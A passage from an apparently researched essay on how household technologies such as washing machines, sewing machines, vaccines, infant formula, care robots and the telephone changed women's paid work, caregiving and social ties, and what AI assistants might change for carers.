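Researchers can check methods like these by applying them to something that should have no effect. In *Reconsidering the relationship between home appliance ownership and married women's labor supply*, Munro (2025) did this with Brazilian data from 1991 to 2010. Munro found a link between washing machines and married women's employment, similar in size to the one in American data from 1960 and 1970, then replaced washing machines with televisions in the same model and got the same result.

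Televisions do not reduce housework, so if the method shows them increasing women's employment as much as washing machines do, it is probably measuring something that the two have in common. For example, families in prosperous towns may own more goods of every kind, and those towns may also have more jobs for women. Some women may also have taken jobs to pay for household goods. In that case, both appliances would have increased employment because people wanted to buy them, not because they saved time.

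The test is not conclusive, because television could have affected employment in its own way, perhaps by changing viewers' ideas about working wives. But it would be a coincidence if this effect were the same size as the effect of doing less laundry. The test also does not apply directly to the Peruvian results, which come from a different method.

A second test by Munro, which is better suited to showing causation, uses differences in the share of women employed in household services and suggests that washing machines reduced married women's participation in paid work. Cheap hired help could bias this result, though, because it may lead families to buy fewer machines and also make it easier for wives to take jobs. Washing machines would then appear to reduce participation even if they did not. Munro concludes only that there is not enough evidence to say that appliances increased married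 women's employment.

### A double day

Appliances could have helped women take paid jobs even though full-time housewives worked about as long at home in 1965 as in the 1920s. The average housewife's hours don't measure the minimum a home needed. The employed wives in the Rhode Island study already managed with about 25 hours a week. Appliances could have let them get more done in that time without shortening the week of a woman who stayed at home. Lugauer's study links appliances to employment, but he likewise told the University of Notre Dame that women may not have spent less time on work at home.

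Cowan made a related argument in *More Work for Mother*. In her account, married women took jobs for reasons other than appliances, such as needing the money, but appliances let them work a double day, with paid work followed by housework. A woman who came home at six could still put clean clothes on her children and a hot meal on the table without a servant.

Cowan agrees with Greenwood and colleagues that appliances removed an obstacle to paid work, but they disagree about whether that was enough to produce much of the rise in women's employment. In Greenwood and colleagues' model, appliances produce 28 points of the rise even if women's relative pay never improves. On Cowan's account, an appliance would have little effect on employment unless a woman also had a reason to take a job.

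### Electricity in the workplace

Electricity also changed the jobs available. In *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity*, Vidart (2024) argues that electricity made skilled work more productive and better paid, and that this work depended less on physical strength, so educated women could earn more outside the home. In a model based on American data, this accounts for a quarter of the rise in women's participation in paid work between 1880 and 1940. Vidart also presents evidence from newly digitised records of early electrification.

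This explanation can hold even if housework did not become much quicker, and the model matches the slow decline in women's hours at home over those decades. We can't simply add Vidart's quarter to the share that Greenwood and colleagues attribute to appliances, because the two models cover different periods and each omits the other's main mechanism.

Vidart's argument also makes other evidence harder to interpret. When electricity reaches a town, families can buy washing machines and employers can run new equipment. If more women then go out to work, a comparison with towns that have no electricity can't show which change was responsible. The Peruvian district comparison has this weakness, and employers' new equipment may help explain why men's participation rose there as well.

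### Earning money with a sewing machine

Some women used a household machine to earn money at home. Singer introduced its first sewing machine for home use in 1856. Its machines cost about $125 when the average family earned around $500 a year, so the company let customers pay five dollars down and three to five dollars a month. It advertised the machine both for making a family's own clothes and for paid dressmaking.

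Arenas-Arroyo (2025), in *'The Queen of Inventions'*, searched old newspapers for the year a Singer sewing machine agent first appeared in each American county. She then used the censuses of 1860, 1870 and 1880 to compare how women's work changed in counties that an agent reached earlier and later. Ten years after an agent arrived, the share of women working as dressmakers or seamstresses had risen by 0.3 percentage points, a 27% increase from the initial 1.1%. Among married women the relative increase was 36%. She found no clear effect for Black women.

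The census probably missed much of this work, since officials often recorded married women who sewed for money as "keeping house". In Boston and New York, city directories show a 20% increase in dressmaking after ten years, while the census shows a 19% fall. Two cities are too few for a reliable estimate, but the gap between the sources suggests that the national figure is too low.

Families also relied less on their children's earnings. Ten years after an agent arrived, school attendance was about 1.7 percentage points higher and the share of children at work was almost a percentage point lower. Work fell most among boys, older children and the children of single mothers.

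The sewing machine raised women's incomes by letting them make more to sell, whereas a washing machine could raise a woman's income only if she used the time it saved for paid work. Dressmaking at home also let a mother watch her children while she worked, and people already considered it respectable.

An AI assistant could offer a similar route. A parent who bakes cakes or teaches music could use one to write advertisements, send invoices and answer customers in the evening. It could also take away work that carers do at home, such as translation or bookkeeping, if customers use an assistant instead of paying someone.

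### Could AI assistants help carers take jobs?

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI assistants at home lead carers to take jobs or work longer hours. *Can AI Free Women from the Mental Load of Caregiving?* (Cooper, 2026) describes a report in which the consulting firm PwC values AI support for unpaid household work at $330 billion, assuming that 40% of people adopt it. That figure includes lower stress as well as time saved, and it is not an estimate of how many people would take a job.

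An AI assistant would probably save little time compared with a working week. In the model by Greenwood and colleagues, appliances free 40 hours a week. Going by the Australian diaries, an assistant might save a woman just under an hour a week on household management, and less than eight hours even if it also did all her shopping. The larger saving might be enough for an extra shift, but not for a full-time job.

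An assistant may be more useful to people who already have jobs. The Straits Times' *Can AI apps be a mum's second brain?* (2026) describes Lisa Green, a medical resident in Kansas City who uses a family assistant called Ollie. Her five-year-old son came home upset because he could not borrow a library book, and the family had not realised that the return day changed each week. A reminder would save Green only a few minutes, but keeping track of many such details is tiring. Cooper cites research in which mothers who carried more of the mental load were more likely to arrive at work exhausted. If an assistant relieved some of that strain, it might help a mother stay in a demanding job, even if it did not lead others to look for one.

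For many carers, the more basic problem is that someone has to be with the children. Childcare problems disrupted the work of 27% of American mothers in 2022–23, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Parents Need Childcare They Can Count On*. An assistant can search for a nursery or rearrange a calendar when a babysitter cancels, but it can't look after a toddler.

Nine mothers interviewed in September 2026 for the Indiana Community Action Poverty Institute's *Mothers Navigating Family & the Workforce* described facing several obstacles at once. One sometimes took her child to work because she had no other childcare, and she also struggled with transport. Others were rejected for job after job. A mother of three with a medical assistant certificate worked seven days a week, in full-time and part-time jobs, to make ends meet. Better household planning would not have solved most of these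 problems. Nine mothers are too few to represent American mothers, however, and the institute chose them from families receiving free diapers.

Pay and the supply of suitable jobs could matter more than anything an assistant does at home. AI is changing workplaces at the same time, much as electricity did. If it creates well-paid jobs with flexible hours, more carers may take them even if their housework takes as long as before. If it replaces such jobs, having less to do at home will not help much. One of the Indiana mothers, who works in fast food, hopes to find a remote job so that she can spend more time with her six children. Her chances depend more on how many such jobs employers still offer than on how quickly an assistant can plan dinners.

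## How technology changed the care of children, the sick and the old

Technology has reduced the work of caring for people mainly by preventing illness. Vaccines and antibiotics spared families weeks of nursing at home. Infant formula also let someone other than the mother feed a baby. Yet American parents spend more time on childcare than they did in the 1970s, and some machines built to care for old people have taken a lot of work to look after. AI assistants mostly give carers advice and help them plan, so people still do the hands-on work.

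### Weeks at the bedside

In Invention & Technology, Cowan counts medicines as household technologies, alongside washing machines and cars. Before vaccines, antibiotics and vitamin supplements, she writes, nursing may have been the most time-consuming part of housework. A child with measles might need a month of care in bed, and pneumonia could mean six months of rest. Women sat up all night with feverish children, changed bandages, washed soiled sheets and made broth. During a cholera epidemic in Oklahoma in 1885, one mother wrote to tell her daughter how to warm a patient's feet with hot bricks and wrap cramped limbs in hot, wet cloths.

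Cowan gives no hours for this work, and the early time diaries suggest that it took less of an ordinary week than she implies. In the 1920s, before antibiotics, housewives in American towns spent about 7 hours a week looking after people of all ages and about 20 on food, according to Ramey's figures. The diaries probably undercounted nursing, because making broth would count as cooking and washing a sick child's sheets as laundry. A mother with a dangerously ill child was also unlikely to keep a diary that week.

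Even if the average was modest, a mother could not know when she would next have to spend a month at home, and Cowan argues that her working full-time could endanger the family's health. Medicine made it much safer for her to take a job. Cowan gives medical technology particular credit for this, though she does not measure its effect against that of kitchen machines.

A vaccine removes a need for care, whereas a washing machine only helps someone meet it. A mother with a washing machine could clean a sick child's sheets faster, but she still had to stay within earshot. If a vaccine kept the child from catching measles, she could go out. Easier washing also led families to want more clean laundry, while a measles vaccine creates no similar demand for more care. Antibiotics fall in between, since the child still gets ill but recovers in days instead of weeks. Medicine can also add to care when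 it saves the life of someone who then needs help for years.

### Childbirth and infant formula

Childbirth often left the family's main carer in need of care herself. Albanesi and Olivetti (2015), in *Gender Roles and Medical Progress*, report that one American mother died for every 125 live births in 1920, and that for each death an estimated twenty others suffered some disability. Maternal deaths fell from 673 per 100,000 births in 1930 to 37 in 1960, as antibiotics, better hospital practice, prenatal care and blood banks spread.

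They measured this burden in disability-adjusted life years, a unit developed by the World Health Organization. It adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with a disability, which are weighted by severity from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death. A year with a condition weighted 0.4 counts as 0.4 of a year lost. On this measure, women lost an average of 1.1 years per pregnancy in 1930 and one month in 1960.

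The size of the fall is uncertain. The figures for how long injuries from childbirth lasted come from the ward of one British obstetrician. Albanesi and Olivetti also had no yearly data on illness after childbirth, so they assumed that it declined as fast as deaths did. That assumption seems to shrink even the strain of a healthy pregnancy, which they estimate at about two months for the 1920s. If those two months had stayed constant, the 1960 figure would be between two and three months, still a small fraction of the burden in 1930.

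They then built a model in which couples choose how many children to have and whether the wife takes a job. In the model, better maternal health accounts for about half of the rise in married women's labour force participation between 1930 and 1960, and about half of the rise in births. This explanation's strength is that it can account for both increases, even though women with more children usually do less paid work. But the model predicts too much growth in participation by 1940 and 1950 and too little after 1960. As with Vidart's estimate for electricity, we can't simply add this half to the share that Greenwood and colleagues credit to appliances.

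Until the early twentieth century, women spent more than 60% of their prime-age years pregnant or nursing, according to *Gender Roles and Technological Progress*, an earlier version of the same research. In the early 1920s two paediatricians developed an infant formula that matched the fat, protein and carbohydrate in human milk. Between 1935 and 1960 the price of Similac, a leading brand, fell by 82% relative to manufacturing wages. Bottle-feeding a baby for a year cost 6% to 10% of a white man's average full-time pay in 1936 and less than 1.5% by 1960.

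Formula lets a father, a grandmother or a paid carer feed a baby, though, as Albanesi and Olivetti point out, it does not greatly reduce the time feeding takes. The mother's hours of care may fall sharply even if the total stays the same. She also gets longer stretches without interruption, because she no longer has to breastfeed on the baby's schedule. Formula helps her in these ways only if someone else is willing to do the feeding.

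### Why childcare hours rose

Most American children born in the late twentieth century never had measles or diphtheria, but their parents did not end up spending less time on them. Ramey and Ramey (2010), in *The Rug Rat Race*, linked 13 national time-diary surveys from 1965 to 2008. They counted childcare as a main activity, including play, homework and driving children around. Their estimates for parents aged 25 to 34 show a fall followed by a large rise:

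| Hours of childcare per week | 1965 | 1975 | 1995 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers without a four-year degree | 13.3 | 11.7 | 13.4 | 15.9 |
| Mothers with a four-year degree | 15.4 | 11.7 | 14.2 | 20.6 |
| Fathers without a four-year degree | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Fathers with a four-year degree | 4.8 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 9.8 |

Most of the increase came between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s. Time on chores was falling, but college-educated mothers also gave up about 10 hours a week of free time (including sleep) between 1975 and 2008. In the surveys up to 2000, time spent on general care of older children or mixed-age groups grew most, followed by travel and activities. Ramey and Ramey cite the sociologist Annette Lareau, who watched middle-class parents fill in enrolment forms, arrange car pools, wash uniforms and stand beside the pitch. Some of the paperwork that families now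 give to AI assistants comes from this kind of parenting.

Ramey and Ramey tested several common explanations and found that none fitted. Childcare hours rose even when averaged over all adults, so the increase can't be due only to keener people becoming parents. Higher family incomes would explain little more than half an hour a week of the increase. Violent crime fell after 1991, just before childcare hours rose, so fear of crime is an unlikely cause. Parents did not seem to enjoy basic childcare more than before, and in 2005 women rated it below cooking and housework. Flexible jobs can't be the main reason either, because hours rose even more among mothers without jobs.

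Their own explanation is competition for college places. Between 1990 and 2005, the number of recent high school graduates enrolled in college rose by 30%, while full-time freshman enrolment at ten elite universities rose by less than 13%. In their model, colleges admit the children whose parents have spent the most time preparing them. When good places are plentiful, less educated parents compete for the last few, and the time they spend on preparation sets the standard for admission. As places become scarce, college-educated parents have to compete with each other, which raises the standard. Everyone then spends longer on preparation, although no more children get in.

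Evidence from Canada gives this explanation some support, since universities there differ less in prestige and childcare time among educated parents changed very little over the same period. But the economist Erik Hurst, in a comment published with the paper, pointed out that the gap between college-educated and other mothers is largest when children are small. In 2003–05, mothers whose youngest child was under 5 spent 27.7 hours a week on childcare if they had a degree and 18.3 if they did not. When the youngest was a teenager, the figures were 5.7 and 4.7 hours. Parents competing for college places would presumably spend more of the extra time on teenagers.

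Ramey and Ramey reply that a mother with a toddler may also have older children, and that surveys that separate care by age do not show that care of young children drove the increase. Hurst thinks parents may instead be spending more time with their children because they are richer, or because all kinds of skills now bring higher pay. Valerie Ramey said in Live Science's *Moms Spending More Time Prepping Kids for Elite Colleges* that none of their evidence was "bulletproof".

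Ortiz-Ospina (2021) reports in *Are parents spending less time with their kids?* that parents' time with children has also risen in many other countries over the past 50 years. The sociologist Judith Treas, quoted by ScienceBlog, attributes a similar increase in an international study to a belief that time with parents is critical to how children develop. France was the only country in that study where mothers' childcare time fell. Competition for American colleges can't explain the increase in other countries, so it is probably only part of the explanation.

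Some of the more recent growth reflects a change in what parents do while they are with their children. The Institute for Family Studies' *Parenting Alone* shows that married American mothers spent about 5.8 waking hours a day with their children in both 2003 and 2023, but hands-on care rose from 1.8 to 2 of those hours. Mothers spent less time doing other things, such as cooking, while a child played nearby. Married fathers' total time with their children rose from about 4 hours to 4.5. These figures begin after most of the increase that Ramey and Ramey found, so they can't show whether the earlier rise also came from parents replacing one kind of time with another.

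Recent American time diaries still show high levels of childcare. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per day parents spent caring for and helping household children*, mothers spent 1.69 hours a day on childcare as their main activity in 2025, about 12 hours a week, and fathers spent 1 hour a day. Mothers with a child under 6 spent 2.53 hours a day, and fathers 1.66. The bureau's *American Time Use Survey* (2026) adds that adults living with a child under 13 had one in their care for another 5.1 hours a day while doing something else. The survey collected no diaries for six weeks in autumn 2025 because of a government shutdown.

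Fathers are narrowing the gap in unpaid work between themselves and mothers. Carrier Management (2026) describes a study of couples with children under 6, in which women did 14.8 more hours of unpaid work a week than men in 2022–24. The gap was 3.8 hours smaller than in 2017–19, and the change seems to have come mainly from men.

### Robots in care homes

Japan has tried harder than most countries to use machines in the care of old people. The anthropologist James Wright studied a Japanese care home that was testing three robots: Hug, which lifted residents; Paro, a furry seal; and Pepper, a humanoid that led exercises. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), Wright argues that such machines tend to create extra work for staff. Care workers had to wheel Hug from room to room and gave up on it within days. When Pepper led a session, a care worker stood beside it and copied its movements so that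 residents would join in.

Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied Japanese nursing homes in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021). They estimated the effects of robots by using regional differences in robot subsidies as an instrumental variable. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less difficulty keeping staff. The monthly pay of regular nurses fell, which the economists interpret as a sign of a lighter workload. The method assumes that subsidy levels were unrelated to other influences on staffing, such as how badly homes needed workers.

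The two studies are compatible. Homes may have needed more people partly because someone had to tend the robots, as in the home Wright observed. But staff retention also improved, which suggests that some robots made the job easier. Neither result supports the hope that robots would let care homes manage with fewer people.

Most robots sold to families have been built to talk. *The Automated Heart* (Hester, 2024) describes Jibo, a small "family robot" whose 2014 advertisement showed it reading a bedtime story and ordering dinner. When it went on sale in 2017 for $900, it could not do either of these things or manage a family calendar. Some owners still became attached to it and grieved when the company announced that its servers would shut down. Lifting, washing and dressing someone are much harder to automate than conversation, and they are the parts of care most likely to injure a carer's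 back.

### What parents use AI for

The best-known figure on AI and parenting comes from Lurie Children's Hospital's *AI and Parenting*, an April 2026 survey of 1,004 American parents, which found that 81% had used AI at least once to help with parenting tasks. Of those users, 43% used it weekly and 15% daily, so about one in eight of all the parents surveyed used it every day. The hospital did not publish the question wording or explain how it recruited the parents. If it found them through an online panel, they may have been more comfortable with technology than most.

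Parents' most common uses of AI were health or medical information (53%), meal planning or grocery lists (49%), advice on behaviour (43%) and help with schoolwork (42%). Two-thirds of parents said AI had reduced their mental load, and on average they thought it saved them 58 minutes a week. Even if that estimate is right, the saving is small compared with the hours of childcare that parents have added since 1975.

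The kinds of care parents give also limit how much time an AI assistant can save. Physical care, such as feeding and bathing, takes up about half the time that mothers with a child under 6 spend on childcare as a main activity. An assistant can tell a mother how to bath a newborn, but she still has to do it. Mothers whose youngest child is between 6 and 12 spend just under two hours a week on the children's education, and fathers spend about 20 minutes. An AI tutor that did all of this would save a mother some time, but not enough to change her week much.

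Parents also spend time checking what AI tells them. Half of parents in the Lurie Children's survey said they always double-checked its parenting advice, and another 41% sometimes did. Yet 31% had followed AI over their own instincts, most often about health. McCloskey (2026) worries in *AI is changing motherhood for the worse* that mothers will come to trust their instincts less. Sometimes they should trust them less, for example when their instinct is to ignore a dangerous symptom. A parent who can ask about every cough and tantrum may also find more things to act on, as mothers did once they learned about germs.

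### Preventing, sharing, helping and monitoring

Vaccines, formula and washing machines affected carers differently, and uses of AI can be sorted the same way. AI can also be used for monitoring, which can give the carer a new task.

| What the tool does | Older example | Possible use of AI at home | What the carer still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a need for care | Measles vaccine | An old man with poor sight has his letters read aloud and pays his own bills | Steps in when something goes wrong |
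| Lets someone else give care | Infant formula | A grandparent gets a child's routine and medicine times without having to ask | Hands over, if the other person is willing |
| Helps the carer | Washing machine | A parent gets a meal plan or an answer about a rash | Gives the care and checks the advice |
| Adds monitoring | Baby monitor | A daughter gets an alert when her father has not left his bed | Responds to alerts, including false ones |

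Most of the uses in the Lurie Children's survey help the carer. Removing the need for care would save time more reliably, but that is harder for an assistant because so many needs are physical. AI may reduce the need for care most through medical research, since a drug that delayed dementia by two years would spare families far more work than any household device.

For old people, the result could depend on what happens after an alert. A sensor that lets a daughter skip a daily visit to check that her father is up saves her an hour, but if it also wakes her twice a week because he left his phone in the kitchen, she may end up with more to do, and her father will see less of her. A useful trial would count the time relatives spend setting up the system and answering its alerts, as well as the visits they no longer make. The Institute for Family Studies finds no major change since about 2005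 in the time Americans spend caring for other adults, but population averages like this would not help much because a small number of people probably do most of that work.

Earlier research suggests that heavy monitoring of children can strain families and lead the children to hide things, so a parent who monitors more could end up knowing less. Wen, Liu and Yao (2025), who cite this research in *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, interviewed 13 American parents, each with a child aged 13 to 15, then asked each pair to design AI helpers for their home. The families imagined a household manager, a private tutor and a family therapist, and wanted clear limits on what these agents could share with one another. Teenagers wanted a say in what their parents would learn. The study can't show how families would behave with a real product, but the request for limits is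 sensible.

### Can a family delegate care?

Parents seem reluctant to delegate some kinds of care to a machine. *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026) reports a survey in which 76% of respondents were less than comfortable with mental health chatbots for children, despite a shortage of therapists. Many of the same parents would probably let AI fill in the forms for a therapist's appointment. The difficult cases lie between these two, in the planning people do for each other.

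Daminger argues that this planning is care as well as work. Someone who plans a child's birthday party well has to know what the child enjoys, who they have fallen out with and what would embarrass them. Daminger expects AI to be an excellent helper with such tasks, but thinks something human would be lost if it took charge of them. She also doubts that it will reduce the total planning. Her own preferences keep changing, for instance when a break in the rain makes her want to go for a run, and keeping an assistant up to date would be another job.

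In Daminger's own research, men left most of the anticipating and monitoring to women, so if planning is essential to caring for someone, many fathers have been missing part of caring for their children. That may be true, but plenty of children feel loved by a father who has never booked a dental appointment, which suggests that at least some planning is only administration.

Hester asks which work people would want machines to take. She complains that "we've inadvertently automated quality time", because screens and robots entertain children while their parents sort the washing. She wants technology to take over lifting, cleaning and administration, so that carers have time to talk. In a 2013 survey that she cites, 86% of nurses had left some care undone on their last shift for lack of time, and they most often skipped comforting or talking with patients. Her preferred model is Buurtzorg,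 a Dutch system in which small teams of nurses manage themselves. Their software handles records and keeps them in touch, and the same nurse can dress a wound, wash someone's hair and stay for a cup of tea.

Daminger and Hester would both give a machine the insurance form and keep the conversation for people, so they disagree less than it first appears. Hester's proposal is easier to apply to nursing, where staff keep records separately from talking to patients. At home, organizing and talking often happen together. A father who packs his daughter's bag for a school trip may learn that she is dreading it, and he would miss this if an assistant drew up the list and she packed alone. But he could let the assistant make the list and still sit with her while she packs.

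## The telephone and contact with family and friends

The telephone helped people, especially women, keep up with friends and relatives they already had. Companies had sold it for business, and critics had warned that it would end visiting or leave nobody in peace. When some American families got the internet in the 1990s, researchers first reported that using it made people lonelier, then found that most of the harm had faded within three years. An AI assistant can also help people reach each other, but unlike a telephone, it can take the other person's place.

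### From business tool to family gossip

Alexander Graham Bell introduced his telephone in 1876, and by 1900 the United States had more than a million. Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn’t the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* (2016) describes how companies first sold telephones to doctors, drugstores and businessmen, who had one at home so the office could reach them. Salesmen promoted the telephone to other households as a way to run errands. According to a 1904 sales handbook quoted in the Small Home Gazette (2019), the telephone "shops in all weather, corrects mistakes, and hastens deliveries".

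Telephone companies did not want customers to chat. Where customers paid a flat rate for local calls, a long chat earned the company almost nothing and could keep other people off the line. In 1909 a telephone manager who wanted fewer of these calls surveyed conversations and classed 30% of them as "idle gossip", lasting 7.5 minutes on average. The survey is only a rough guide, because the manager decided which calls were idle, but it suggests that many customers chatted anyway.

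In *Gardez le contact!* (1990), the sociologist Claude Fischer argues that the telephone industry's managers expected people to use the telephone like the telegraph because they saw it as the telegraph's descendant. Customers socialised on it anyway, and Fischer gives them all the credit for the change.

Advertising eventually followed. As early as 1911, a Californian company promised that a farmer's wife with a telephone could not be lonesome. In the 1920s the wider industry began to promote the telephone for socializing. A Bell advertisement from 1921 described relatives catching up on family gossip every Thursday night, and a 1931 sales manual recommended regular calls on the grounds that friendships did not last long on letters alone. Reed (2000), in *Book Review*, mentions that managers had a commercial reason for the change, having noticed that more Americans were buying cars than telephones.

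*Disciplining Telephone Users*, a conference paper on the years 1880 to 1920, argues by contrast that the companies largely succeeded in teaching people to use the telephone efficiently, so that by the 1920s Americans answered promptly and used set phrases. Both accounts could be right, since people may have learned the companies' telephone manners and still gossiped on the phone.

Some critics feared that the telephone would reduce contact with friends, and others that it would allow too much. In 1926 the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic men's organisation, asked whether it was breaking up home life and the habit of visiting friends. Three years later an American professor complained that neighbours could now turn leisure into "a series of interruptions". John J. Carty, the chief engineer of AT&T, was more hopeful, predicting in 1907 that a world telephone system would join everyone in "one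 brotherhood". Smithsonian magazine concludes that neither the hopes nor the fears came true, though sales calls at dinner arguably support the professor's complaint.

### Three Californian towns

Fischer examined these claims in *America Calling* (1992), a history of the American telephone up to 1940. A reader's summary, *Claude Fischer's America Calling* (2013), lists the five studies behind it. Fischer used advertisements and industry documents to study how companies marketed the telephone, and he analysed how it spread across the country. He followed three towns near San Francisco (Antioch, Palo Alto and San Rafael) through newspapers and telephone and government records. He tested whether a household's occupation, distance from the town centre or number of women predicted whether it had a telephone. Finally, he interviewed 35 elderly people in the three towns.

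He found that people used the telephone mainly to strengthen ties they already had, rather than to talk to distant strangers as its promoters had imagined. It also made gatherings easier to organise, so people held more of them and saw each other more often. Later French research fits the finding about existing ties. Rivière, in *Le téléphone*, reports that people telephoned a narrower circle than they met in person, mostly intimates, and that half of those they called lived within ten kilometres.

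The evidence that the telephone led to more visits is weaker. To show that it did, researchers would need to know how often the same people saw their friends before and after getting a telephone. Subscription records don't include visits, and elderly people may misremember how often they saw friends decades earlier. Smithsonian magazine mentions mid-century research in which people with telephones wrote more letters than people without. That counts against the idea that calls replaced letters, but sociable people may have been keener on both. Reed also questions how Fischer sampled some of his documents.

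Fischer concluded that the telephone had not significantly changed American culture, a conclusion the 2013 summary describes as puzzling. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a change. If people kept the same friends but spoke to them weekly instead of monthly, a cultural historian might see little difference, while a widow living alone might see a large one.

### Company for women, and another duty

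By the 1980s many scholars doubted that household technology had done much for women, partly because appliances had not clearly reduced the hours housewives worked. Fischer presented the telephone as an exception. Companies had marketed it to women as a help with housework, but women used it for their own social purposes.

*Women Speak*, a book on women and mobile phones, gives his three reasons: women were more isolated than men, they were responsible for keeping up the household's social ties, and they enjoyed sociable conversation more and were better at it. Michèle Martin, who wrote a history of the early telephone, told Smithsonian magazine that it gave housebound wives much more social contact without the enormous work of keeping up appearances for visitors. Figures for housework would not show this benefit, because a farm wife who talked to her sister for ten minutes was less alone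 but had just as much work to do afterwards.

Fischer's second reason can also be read less favourably, because keeping up social ties can be work. In *The Female World of Cards and Holidays*, the anthropologist Micaela di Leonardo (1987) calls the work of keeping relatives in different households in touch "kin work". It includes visits, letters, telephone calls, presents and holiday gatherings, as well as the thinking behind them. In the Italian-American families she studied in northern California, men rarely did any of it. One businessman remembered that his family tried to celebrate holidays after his mother died, but "it just didn't materialize". When he and his wife later separated, he saw much less of his extended family, until his son's girlfriend moved in and began cooking the holiday dinners.

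Women could cut back on kin work more easily than on childcare, but they felt guilty when they did. One woman who worked full-time and visited her elderly mother every weekend apologised for not having had her grown children over for about six months.

Lana Rakow, who studied telephone use in a small Midwestern community, called women's calls "gendered work", because the community left them to women, and "gender work", because making them confirmed people's beliefs about what women were naturally good at. Women told her that the telephone brought them support and gratification but also added to their social responsibilities. Fischer also wrote that the telephone may have put pressure on women to do more advising, comforting and organising. Valerie Frissen described women "functioning as operators in the home", answering the telephone and making the family's calls.

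Easier contact could raise expectations much as easier washing did. A daughter who lived 200 miles away in 1890 could write to her mother once a month without seeming neglectful. Once they both had telephones, a month of silence might need an explanation. Nobody seems to have measured how far such expectations rose. A weekly call can also be a pleasure as well as a duty. In Australia, Ann Moyal found that older women valued the telephone for company and that it made migrant women feel less imprisoned. Moyal studied only women, so her findings can't show how much less the telephone meant to men.

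The same pattern held for email. In *Using E-Mail for Personal Relationships*, Boneva, Kraut and Frohlich drew on four years of data and found that women were more likely than men to keep up with relatives by email and found email contact with family and friends more gratifying.

### When the internet seemed to make people lonely

In 1995 and 1996, researchers in Pittsburgh gave 93 families a computer and internet access. They recruited the families through four high school journalism programmes and four community development organisations. Software recorded how long each person spent online, how much email they handled and how many websites they visited. Participants also answered questions about their social life and well-being before they started and again in May 1997.

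*Internet paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) reported on 169 people in 73 of the households. The more people used the internet, the less they communicated with their family, the more their circles of friends shrank, and the more their loneliness, stress and symptoms of depression increased. The researchers called this a paradox because people used the internet mainly to communicate, which usually does them good. The New York Times put the study on its front page under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace". However, the changes were small. The average participant's local social circle shrank from 24 people to 23.

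The team surveyed the families again in February 1998, two to three years after they had gone online. In Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues' *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (2001), a chapter based on an article they published in full in 2002, they compare the first report's results for 169 people with follow-up results for 208 members of the original families:

| Outcome | With more internet use, first 12–18 months | With more internet use, over 2–3 years |
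|---|---|---|
| Local and distant social circles | Shrank | No overall effect |
| Communication within the family | Fell | No overall effect |
| Stress | Rose | Rose |
| Symptoms of depression | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Loneliness | Rose | Rose at first, then no effect |

They also began a second study, of 446 people in 216 households that had recently bought a computer or a television. They meant it to be an experiment in which a random half of the computer buyers got free internet service and the other half got $225. But within six months 84% of those given money had bought internet access themselves, and 94% of those given free service were online, so the two groups differed too little to compare usefully. The researchers instead tracked whether people who used the internet more changed differently over the following year, after adjusting for differences at the start.

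This time the results were mostly neutral or good. Heavier users saw more of their friends and family in person, and their social circles grew. They also became more stressed, less knowledgeable about Pittsburgh and less keen to stay there. The study relied on people's own reports of their internet use, which matched the automatic records only moderately well. It also could not rule out that people whose social lives were already improving went online more.

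The average hid a difference by personality. Among people who used the internet more, those who were outgoing became less lonely, while introverts became lonelier. This fit a "rich get richer" pattern, in which people with plenty of friends gained most. Kiesler and colleagues had also considered the opposite possibility, that shy people would benefit most because they could find company online that they lacked nearby.

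The first study's results may well have been right for 1996. Few of the families' friends and relatives were online then, so time on the internet could easily take family members away from people they were close to. By 1998 the number of Americans with internet access at home had more than quadrupled, and a participant could email a cousin or a schoolfriend. The participants had also become more experienced, and websites had improved. The researchers thought changes in the internet probably mattered more than differences between their two samples, but they could not separate these explanations with their data.

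Findings about families in their first year with an AI assistant could date just as quickly, whether they are good or bad. Experiments may run into the same problem if families in the comparison group start using a free chatbot. But the recovery in Pittsburgh is less reassuring about AI than it first seems. The internet probably became better for friendships because more friends joined it. If someone talks to a chatbot instead of calling a friend, the friend getting a chatbot as well won't help the friendship.

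### Using AI to reach other people

Fischer wrote in 2012 that people usually use new technologies to do what they have always wanted to do, including staying in touch. He added, in a passage quoted in LIRNEasia's *ICTs and loneliness* (2012), that books and television did not become sociable in this way. New devices therefore do not always bring people together.

An AI assistant can help people keep in touch or replace that contact. If it translates a grandmother's letter, suggests a kinder opening for an apology or reminds a man to ring his brother, it helps two people communicate. If the man tells the assistant about his day instead of ringing his brother, it has taken the brother's place. Some uses are harder to classify. An agent that writes and sends birthday greetings without anyone reading them keeps up the appearance of contact, but the sender may not know what the greetings say.

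Many people already use AI to help with their messages. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues classed about 8% of messages to ChatGPT as requests for help with personal writing or communication, and about 4.5% as translation. These figures overstate how much people use it to communicate with friends and relatives, because the first category includes job applications and the second includes work documents.

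Experiments suggest that this help can improve a conversation as long as nobody suspects it. In 2023 Jess Hohenstein and colleagues asked pairs of strangers to discuss a topic by text, and gave some of them AI-generated replies to choose from. People who used the suggestions wrote faster and more positively, and their partners felt closer to them and found them more cooperative. But people who suspected their partner of using AI rated that partner worse. The tool offered only short replies, though, and strangers have no shared past that would make a message sound unlike the sender.

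In the same year, Bingjie Liu and colleagues tested a closer relationship by asking 208 adults to write to an imaginary good friend, Taylor, about something in their lives. The participants then read Taylor's reply. Those told that AI had helped with the reply thought Taylor had made less effort, and they felt less satisfied with the friendship and less sure of it. They reacted in much the same way when another person had helped, so they seem to object to outside help in general. People might be more forgiving of a real friend they had known for twenty years.

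Effort matters less for some kinds of help. Few people would resent a brother who called because his phone had reminded him, and a translation shows that somebody wanted to be understood. Translation could also help a grandmother and grandchild who do not share a language. Cheap calls let migrants hear relatives abroad, but they could not overcome that barrier.

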